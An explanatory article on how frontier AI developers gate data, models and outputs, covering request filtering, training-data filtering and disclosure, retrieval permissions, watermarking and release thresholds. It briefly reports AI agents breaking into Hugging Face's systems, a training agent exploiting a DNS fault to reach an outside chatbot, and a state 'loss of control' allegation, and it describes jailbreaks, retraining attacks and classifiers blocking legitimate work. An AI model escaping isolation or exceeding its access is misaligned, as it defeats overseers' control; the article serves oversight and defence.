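# Release gating in frontier AI: how developers control which data, models and outputs reach users

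## The path from a trained model to a user's screen

Release gating is the practice of checking an AI system at set points between development and public release, and holding it back if it fails a check. Each check is called a release gate, and data, a model or a single answer must pass it before moving one stage closer to users. Release gating matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because a model that helps a pharmacist or a network engineer can also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. Developers use safeguards with these models, meaning any measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse, or of actions by the model that nobody authorised.

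### Hosted models and published weights

How much a developer can gate depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet, either from an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software connect to the model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) says that because people use a hosted model without possessing it, the provider can restrict access and monitor what they do with it.

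Published weights, often called open weights, are files that anyone can download and run. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The developer cannot see what people ask or recall the copies, so the decision to publish is its last point of control. A company that hosts an open model for its customers can add filters, but a user who dislikes them can run the same files elsewhere.

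Hosting also has a drawback, because a hosted model's guardrails can block people with legitimate requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. The company turned to open-weight models for help.

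### The stages, from data to withdrawal

A hosted model passes eight points where its developer can stop it or narrow its use. Companies divide the work differently, so the roles named here are typical.

Data engineers and lawyers first decide which text, code and images may enter the training set. They check the data's origin and licence, and look for personal content and material that an outsider may have planted to corrupt the model. A mistake at this stage surfaces late, for example when the finished model outputs a private record, and fixing it may require retraining the model.

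Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at a given moment. Research leads decide which checkpoint goes forward based on tests of its abilities and behaviour, and meanwhile they keep it in an isolated computing environment. This isolation can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools, was working on a search task in training when it exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names with addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the work two and a half hours after that.

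Safety and product teams next let employees use the model before customers do, to find out whether it behaves the same way on real tasks as it did in tests. Sometimes it behaves differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees encountered new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

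Senior management makes the release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The reviewers compare the model's abilities with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards before release. The main risk at this stage is that a test underestimates the model's abilities, because every later safeguard is then based on the wrong estimate.

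Developers can release a model under different restrictions for different users. An access tier is a class of users who get the same model under the same restrictions, and policy staff decide who belongs in which tier after checking identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 carries safety classifiers that can decline a request, while Mythos 5 does not. A classifier is a smaller automated system that sorts requests or answers into allowed and disallowed. Tier assignment can fail by letting an impostor into a permissive tier or by shutting a genuine researcher out of it.

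Once the model is in service, software makes most of the decisions about what reaches users. Policy staff write the rules and set the cut-offs, and classifiers apply them to each request and answer. This system fails when it blocks a harmless question or when a user gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that evades them.

Monitoring can detect misuse that a single request cannot reveal. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to find users engaged in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or the illicit copying of its models. 日本時事新聞 notes that this after-the-fact search can draw on evidence from several accounts at once. Investigators can then close accounts or report them. Monitoring typically fails when someone spreads misuse thinly over many accounts and no investigator connects them.

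The last step is withdrawal. An incident team decides whether to take a version offline, after checking that the fault is real and that an earlier version is safe to restore. This step fails if the team acts too slowly or restores a version with the same fault.

### One request, step by step

When a quotation system for industrial safety equipment sends a routine product search to a hosted model, the request usually goes through six steps. The order of the checks varies between services.

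1. **Account check.** The service reads the key that came with the request and looks up the account: whether it is in good standing, and which models its tier may use.
2. **Usage limit.** A counter compares the account's recent traffic with its allowance. The limit shares out computing power, and it also slows down anyone who is trying thousands of phrasings in search of a jailbreak.
3. **Input check.** A classifier scores the text of the request before the model works on it.
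4. **Model.** The model writes an answer, or declines in its own words because its training disposes it to.
5. **Output check.** A classifier scores the answer, since an innocent-looking question can draw out harmful text. On many services this happens while the words are still appearing, so a user may see the start of an answer that then breaks off.
6. **Log.** The service stores the request, the answer and the results of the checks for a set time. Monitoring depends on this record. According to longform.social, a secondary source, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and offers no exemption.

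The product search is a real case. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's reply through a group of classifiers on its Azure cloud service, and the filter returned an error instead of an answer. In a forum post, *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, the developer concluded that the product's name probably contained a chemical term, which the filter had matched regardless of the industrial setting. This is one user's diagnosis, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

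When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic returns a technically successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so a program that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as an answer. Anthropic's general guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, distinguishes this from an error code, returned when the input fails a validation check, and from ordinary text, returned when the model itself declines. A count of blocks that doesn't separate these outcomes will mix classifier blocks with the model's own refusals.

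A service may handle a blocked request with a fallback, sending it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes an optional setting that makes the API retry a blocked Fable 5 request on Claude Opus 4.8 and mark the reply to show that it did.

### Blocking the harmless and passing the harmful

Four measures describe how well such a chain performs. Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

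- The **base rate** is the share of all requests that are harmful. Here it is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch. If they stop 900 of the 1,000, recall is 90%.
- The **false refusal rate** is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. If they stop 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, the rate is 0.5%.
- **Failure exposure** is the number of harmful failures users can meet before someone finds a fault and stops it. Suppose a bad update makes 2 answers in every 10,000 harmful, and the team needs six hours to notice and withdraw it. In six hours the service handles 250,000 requests, so the exposure is 50.

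A classifier typically produces a score, and its operator chooses the score above which it blocks a request. Lowering this cut-off raises recall but also raises the false refusal rate. With a lower cut-off, the imagined service might catch 950 harmful requests instead of 900 and block 20,000 harmless ones instead of 4,995. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. The extra false refusals could be justified if the 50 additional harmful requests sought help with a pathogen, but not if they were insults. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier or more information about the user.

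Developers also have to choose what happens when the check itself breaks down, for example because the classifier's server stops responding. A gate that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed refuses them all until the check works again. About 41,700 requests would arrive during an hour-long outage of the imagined filter. Failing open would let about 42 harmful ones reach the model, or more if attackers noticed the outage, while failing closed would turn away more than 41,600 harmless ones.

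Application developers need to know whether a response can arrive when the filter fails to check it. Microsoft advises them to confirm that the filter's result contains no error object, which implies that it can. OpenAI took the opposite approach with Control Room, the system that authorises and stops model jobs on its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every request for model output is denied if Control Room becomes unavailable. This arrangement covers research, where an outage delays experiments. Denying every request would be more disruptive in OpenAI's public service, which has separate means of taking a model down, because an outage there would cut off paying customers.

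### How the practice developed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released a small version first, then larger ones, and finally the full weights that November. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2024) later explained that controlling access through an API "enables policy enforcement". Developers began publishing written rules for release decisions in 2023. That year METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic published the first in September. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the first version of OpenAI's policy to 18 December 2023. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May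 2024. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies included safeguards for deployment, but only nine stated conditions for halting a deployment.

### A review between each stage and the next

The most recent of these accounts, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, because the safeguards change between stages.

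During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it considers alignment, the training of a model to act as its developers intend, not yet dependable enough to prevent harm on its own. Much of the isolation ends when staff start using the model. 日本時事新聞 explains that the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it does. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves, and installs the same misuse classifiers that the public version will have. Public release adds users who intend harm, so OpenAI runs further attacks on the safeguards, reviews the alerts from staff use again and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

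According to OpenAI, the reviews have had consequences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the leak through the training environment, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It is less clear who conducts each review. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, wording that does not require it to examine all of them.

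All of this is the developer's own account of its gate, and others dispute how well the gate has worked. California sued OpenAI in the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested this allegation. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires.

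## Which data may be trained on, read and kept

OpenAI's four outside evaluators may receive access to training data. Evaluators with such access can judge the data only if the developer has kept track of what went in. Training sets for frontier models contain trillions of words, too many for anyone to read through afterwards, so the record has to come from the procedure that admitted the data. Once the model is in service, its operator also has to decide what the model may read while answering, how long to keep conversations, and how to mark the answers as machine-made.

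### Admitting data to a training set

Developers vary the order of the checks, often to save computing time, but a full admission procedure includes these steps.

1. **Source record.** An engineer notes where the material came from, who collected it and when. For web pages, the note names the crawler, the program that copied them.
2. **Licence or opt-out check.** Lawyers read the licence for material that the company buys or downloads as a package. For web pages, software looks for a refusal from the site's owner, usually in robots.txt, a small file listing what crawlers may copy.
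3. **Personal-data check.** Software searches for phone numbers, identity numbers, medical details and the like, and masks them or drops the document.
4. **Deduplication.** Software removes repeated copies. A model that has seen a passage hundreds of times is more likely to recite it, and a page that its owner has withdrawn may survive as a copy on another site.
5. **Hazard filter.** Keyword lists or classifiers take out text that could help someone make a weapon, along with illegal material.
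6. **Manifest.** The team lists every version of every dataset, the filters it went through and their settings. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The record of each checkpoint then names the dataset versions that went into it.

The manifest helps a developer find which models were trained on bad data. Suppose version 7 of a dataset turns out to include a stolen archive of medical letters. The manifest shows that two checkpoints used version 7 and a third used version 6, so the developer can withdraw two models and leave the third in service. Without a manifest, it would have to suspect all three. Removing the letters from version 8 protects only future models, because the two affected ones have already been trained on the letters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025),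 a study by Anthropic researchers, notes that methods for making a finished model forget something often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage useful abilities.

In the EU, the legal basis for the opt-out check is a 2019 directive that lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) turns this into commitments for the companies that sign it. They agree to set out their copyright policy in a single document and to assign responsibility for it within the company. Their crawlers must follow robots.txt, respect technical barriers and exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under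 the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), the Code envisages a published list of those sites.

These commitments leave developers a lot of discretion. The Code requires a copyright policy but doesn't prescribe what it must contain, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes this as "a fairly loose requirement". Robots.txt covers only the website it belongs to, so a novelist can't use it to protect a copy of her book on someone else's site.

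### What developers must disclose about training data

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. It covers every stage of training and has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data (material produced by other AI models). For crawled pages, a provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

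The Commission asks for less about other sources, to protect trade secrets. A provider has to state only whether it has licensed data from rights holders and, if so, what kind (text, images, audio or video). It has to name private datasets only if they are already publicly known, and it does not have to list individual works or the proportion of data from each source.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one of the strongest current models but leaves much undisclosed. The table lists entries from the summary beside the questions they don't answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages.

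| Item in the template | OpenAI's entry | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | How much came from each source |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Which of its dated editions |
| Crawled domain names | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | Whether a given site is in the data |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Who crawled before OpenAI's founding in December 2015, and which opt-outs they followed |
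| Use of prompts to the model | No | How this fits with the next entry, under which OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | Which measures OpenAI used |

The two entries on user data may be consistent if OpenAI took "the model" to mean Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. OpenAI applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a provider keeps training a model on new data, the Commission wants the summary updated every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change it. Between updates, no public record shows which data a particular version was trained on.

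OpenAI reports that it respects robots.txt and filters out piracy sites, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets as a signal. The Code describes a different list, which would come from European courts and authorities.

Other providers have been similarly vague. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By August, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of the three work, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No provider had listed the websites it crawled. The lab's average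 grades were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The lab bases its grades on its own reading of the law. It scores 242 questions as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, then weights them by importance. One person scores a summary and another checks the result. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form and can't establish whether the answers are true. The company Bria earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little.

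The Commission's AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking work by work what a model learned from. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had stayed out of informal talks.

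California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, similarly requires developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level description of its training datasets, including their sources or owners and the dates of collection. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. They can give the number of data points as a range. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022. The act gives no regulator a right to inspect the data and sets no penalty, so it would have to be enforced through other California law.

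### Removing hazardous text before training

A hazard filter is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Later safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where a jailbreak or further training can bring it out. In August 2025, two groups published experiments that tested how well filtering works. Both trained matching models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

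O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their filter was a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one:

- A keyword list looked for biology terms associated with dangerous research. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed at this point.
- A small classifier could then read each remaining document and judge whether the content was hazardous or ordinary biology.

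Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers also tried the keyword list alone. It removed 9.36% of documents from the higher-quality text used in the last phase of training, while the full cascade removed 4.96%. By the classifier's judgement, nearly half of what the keywords would have deleted was acceptable, so a developer that relies on keywords alone saves effort but loses a lot of ordinary science.

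The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that correlates with the ability to do harm but isn't itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, whereas random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

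Filtering showed its clearest advantage when the researchers attacked the finished models by training them further on a separate collection of biology papers about the hazardous topics. This training made two passes through the collection, 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but it failed quickly even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia text. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them. However, each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could run a much longer one.

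The researchers also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones. Training on the made-up documents had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models guess.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested the resulting models on similar questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 percentage points above chance, which is the 33% reduction the researchers report. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or natural science at the setting they chose. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model, which knows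 far more.

The researchers also compared six ways of detecting harmful text, using documents that an AI model had written for the test. The best was a large model with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team tried it as a second check after the small one. This combination slightly increased dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it, probably because real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents. A release team should therefore judge a filter by training a small model on the text it lets through, as well as by its score on labelled samples.

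In 2026, researchers began removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and they report that this suppresses unwanted knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge. They also found that the filtered models could still learn to refuse requests on the missing subject, despite earlier worries that they couldn't. It is still unclear how the benefit changes as models grow, because testing this means training several large models.

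It is hard to tell how widely frontier developers filter their training data. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions removing hazardous biological knowledge, but Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements about filtering and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

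Filtering training data also cannot stop a model from using a dangerous document that someone pastes into the prompt or that a search tool finds, and a better classifier would not change this. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a research abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person with the search tool could read the document directly, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a hosted service could leave dual-use knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a specialist library. That would work only if the service controls what the model reads for each user.

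### Checking permission before the model reads

Many companies use retrieval to connect a model to their own files. When an employee asks a question, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The EU's training summary doesn't have to cover these files unless the model learns from them, so the company that connects the files has to control them.

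Suppose a company plans to close its Leeds warehouse, and only the board and the personnel department may open the file containing the plan. Dana, who works in sales, asks the company's assistant whether any warehouses will close next year. If the assistant's search system runs under an administrator's account, it can open every file in the company, so it finds the plan and adds a passage from it to the prompt. The model then replies that Leeds will close in March. Dana has learned the content of a file she may not open, and the file system's log shows only that the assistant read it.

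Telling the model to keep confidential files secret is a weak remedy. The model may fail to recognise that the passage is confidential, or Dana may phrase her question in a way that gets around the instruction. A filter on the answer does little better, because "Leeds will close in March" looks like any other sentence. The reliable place for the check is between the search and the prompt:

1. The assistant passes on Dana's identity along with her question.
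2. The search system finds matching passages and asks the file store whether Dana may open each source file now.
3. It discards the passages that she may not see, and their titles too.
4. The model receives what is left and answers from it, or replies that it has found nothing.

File titles need protection too, because a reply such as "you don't have access to *Leeds closure plan*" would reveal the plan's existence. Permissions also need to be current. Search systems often keep a copy of each file's permissions to save time, so if Dana left the personnel department this morning, a system using yesterday's copy would still show her the department's files. Similarly, if a director shares a saved chat in which the assistant quoted the plan, people without access to the plan can read the quote.

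Sensitivity labels are a cruder form of control. A company attaches a label, such as "Highly confidential", to a file or an email, and software can exclude anything with that label from processing. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* announced this option for business customers on 2 December 2026. A customer picks labels from Microsoft's Purview system, and Claude then won't read files or email with those labels through its Microsoft 365 connection or its add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook.

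Anthropic calls the feature a "best-effort filter" that depends on the labels Microsoft reports. It doesn't cover all files or all places where Claude runs, and Anthropic warns customers not to use it in place of their own access controls. The setting is off until an account owner turns it on. Some organisations can't use it, including those that have switched on the option for US health-privacy rules.

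Labels and permissions protect against different mistakes. If the Leeds plan has a blocked label, Claude won't read it for Dana or even for the director who wrote it. If the director forgot to label it, the filter won't block it, and only the permission check protects it. A company needs the permission check for every file, and can add labels to the few that no AI system should process.

Microsoft's controls show how coverage can vary. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that, from April 2026, companies would be able to block its Copilot assistant from processing labelled Office files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's own computer. Another Microsoft setting stops connected services from analysing the content of labelled files. In June, Microsoft extended it from some to all such services in Word,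 Excel and PowerPoint. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) notes that administrators won't find this setting in the usual Purview portal.

An administrator can easily test all of these controls by placing a file with an invented phrase in each storage location, then asking the assistant about the phrase from an account without access to the file. If any reply contains the phrase, there is a gap in the controls.

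### Keeping conversations for monitoring

After the model answers, the operator has to decide how long to store the exchange. Investigators rely on old conversations, for example to spot attempts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But customers often don't want their conversations stored. A law firm or a hospital may have promised its own clients that no outside company will keep their information.

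Suppose an attacker splits a harmful project into 40 innocent-looking questions and asks one a day. With a 30-day log, an investigator who opens the account on the last day can read the most recent 30 and may recognise the project. Without a log, each question can only be judged on its own. The attacker could avoid this detection even with a 30-day log by asking one question a week, since only four or five would be on file at once.

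To monitor the use of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic retains data for 30 days with no exemptions, so a customer that can't accept any retention has to use a less capable model. In 2025 OpenAI also kept API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it let approved customers opt for zero retention.

Intermediate arrangements exist, but each has a weakness. An operator can keep only the conversations a classifier flagged, but it then loses the ones the classifier missed. It can store classifier scores without the text, which lets investigators count suspicious requests but not read them. Or it can leave the log with the customer and ask for it when needed, which fails if the customer is misusing the model.

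A user who refuses to let a company train on her conversations hasn't asked it to delete them, and the company may still keep them for monitoring. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless they opt out, but it has excluded API customers' data from training by default since March 2023. Under its August 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses.

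Stored conversations are also a liability, since thieves can steal them and courts can demand them. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order lasted until September. It didn't apply to API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A court can therefore make a developer keep data beyond the retention period in its contract.

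### Marking what the model produces

The last data decision is about outputs. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot, to label deepfakes, and to mark machine-made or machine-edited content in a way that software can read. The maximum fine is the same as for a missing training summary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that over 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the law.

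Metadata, which is information attached to a file, is one of the two kinds of mark that developers mainly use. Content Credentials, the best-known form, follow a standard called C2PA and record which tool made or edited a file. The tool adds a digital signature, so anyone can detect a later change to the record or the content. Credentials can hold a detailed history, but they are easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't carry them and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures.

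A watermark is part of the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image that a detector can find but people can't see. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, but it holds much less information than metadata. OpenAI uses both Content Credentials, which are a form of metadata, and a watermark called SynthID for images and audio. It also offers a public tool for checking files. None of these measures watermarks text, which is what GPT-6 Astra produces.

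Text is harder to mark because a copied paragraph brings no file with it and has no pixels to adjust. Researchers at the University of Maryland published one solution in 2023, which works through the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with what chance would produce:

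z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text would contain about 100 green tokens. If a 200-token answer contains 140, *z* is 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts.

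The method can fail on short or reworded answers. By the same formula, a 20-token answer with the same 70% share of green tokens has a *z* of only 1.8. If someone rewords the longer answer until 112 green tokens remain, its *z* falls to 1.7. A detector that reports a watermark only above 4 would miss both. It would also wrongly flag about 32 of every million human-written texts, which is a small share but a serious matter for a student accused of cheating. Code and plain facts are hard to watermark at any length because the model has few alternative words to choose from.

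A detected watermark is good evidence that content came from a particular system, but a missing one shows very little, because the content may have lost its watermark or come from an open-weight model whose user switched watermarking off. Before release, a developer can test how well the watermark survives by cropping, compressing, translating and rewording a sample of marked outputs, then counting how many the detector still recognises.

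Watermarks also help developers decide what goes into the next training set. Web crawls pick up a growing amount of machine-written text, and a developer can check pages for its own watermark, then record the marked ones as synthetic or leave them out. This check will usually miss text from other companies' models, because only the holder of a watermark's key can test for it.

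## Deciding whether a model may be released

When training has produced a promising checkpoint, the developer must decide whether anyone outside the company may use it. The executives who make this decision can't test everything the model might do for millions of users, so they rely on a few weeks of tests and an argument that connects the results to the planned use.

### From candidate to decision

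Developers organise the work differently and often repeat parts of it, but a complete release decision includes eight steps.

1. **Freeze the candidate.** The team chooses one checkpoint and stops changing it, because a test result applies only to the version that produced it. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.
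2. **Test capability with safeguards off.** Testers remove the filters and give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, to find out the most it can do. According to METR, developers typically schedule such tests during training, before release and after it.
3. **Compare with thresholds.** Specialists judge whether the results reach any of the company's capability thresholds.
4. **Test the safeguards.** People and automated attackers try to get harmful help from the model despite its training and filters.
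5. **Test the model's own conduct.** Testers give the model a legitimate task and an opportunity to exceed its permissions, then watch whether it takes the opportunity.
6. **Write the argument.** The team sets out why the evidence shows that the model is safe enough for a stated use. This document is called a safety case.
7. **Decide.** Someone with the authority to refuse approves, delays or rejects the release.
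8. **Record the conditions.** The record names the checkpoint, the people who may use it, the safeguards that must be running and the changes that would require a new decision.

Capability testing comes early because it determines how good the safeguards have to be. A filter that misses one attack in 100 may be adequate for a model that can write only crude malware, but not for one that can break into a hospital's network unaided.

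### Thresholds and stopping rules at three developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions (OpenAI, 2026).

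Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different terms. The table's information on who decides at these two companies comes partly from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three areas | A separate set for each risk, such as help with novel biological weapons or a doubling of the pace of AI research | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds that give early warning |
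| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee | The company, which refers high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| What holds a model back | Risks that the safeguards don't sufficiently minimise | Inadequate safeguards, but since February 2026 with an exception for competition | An alert threshold reached without an approved response plan |

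Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it added an exception when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer achieves little if a less careful one then takes the lead. The argument against it is that the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

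All three policies leave the final step to judgement. OpenAI, for example, has to decide what counts as "sufficiently" minimising a risk, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the best-documented recent decision of this kind. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

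- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its model Astra. Before it had a firm rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

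OpenAI published more evidence in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but the score is hard to interpret because its training data may have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

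Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

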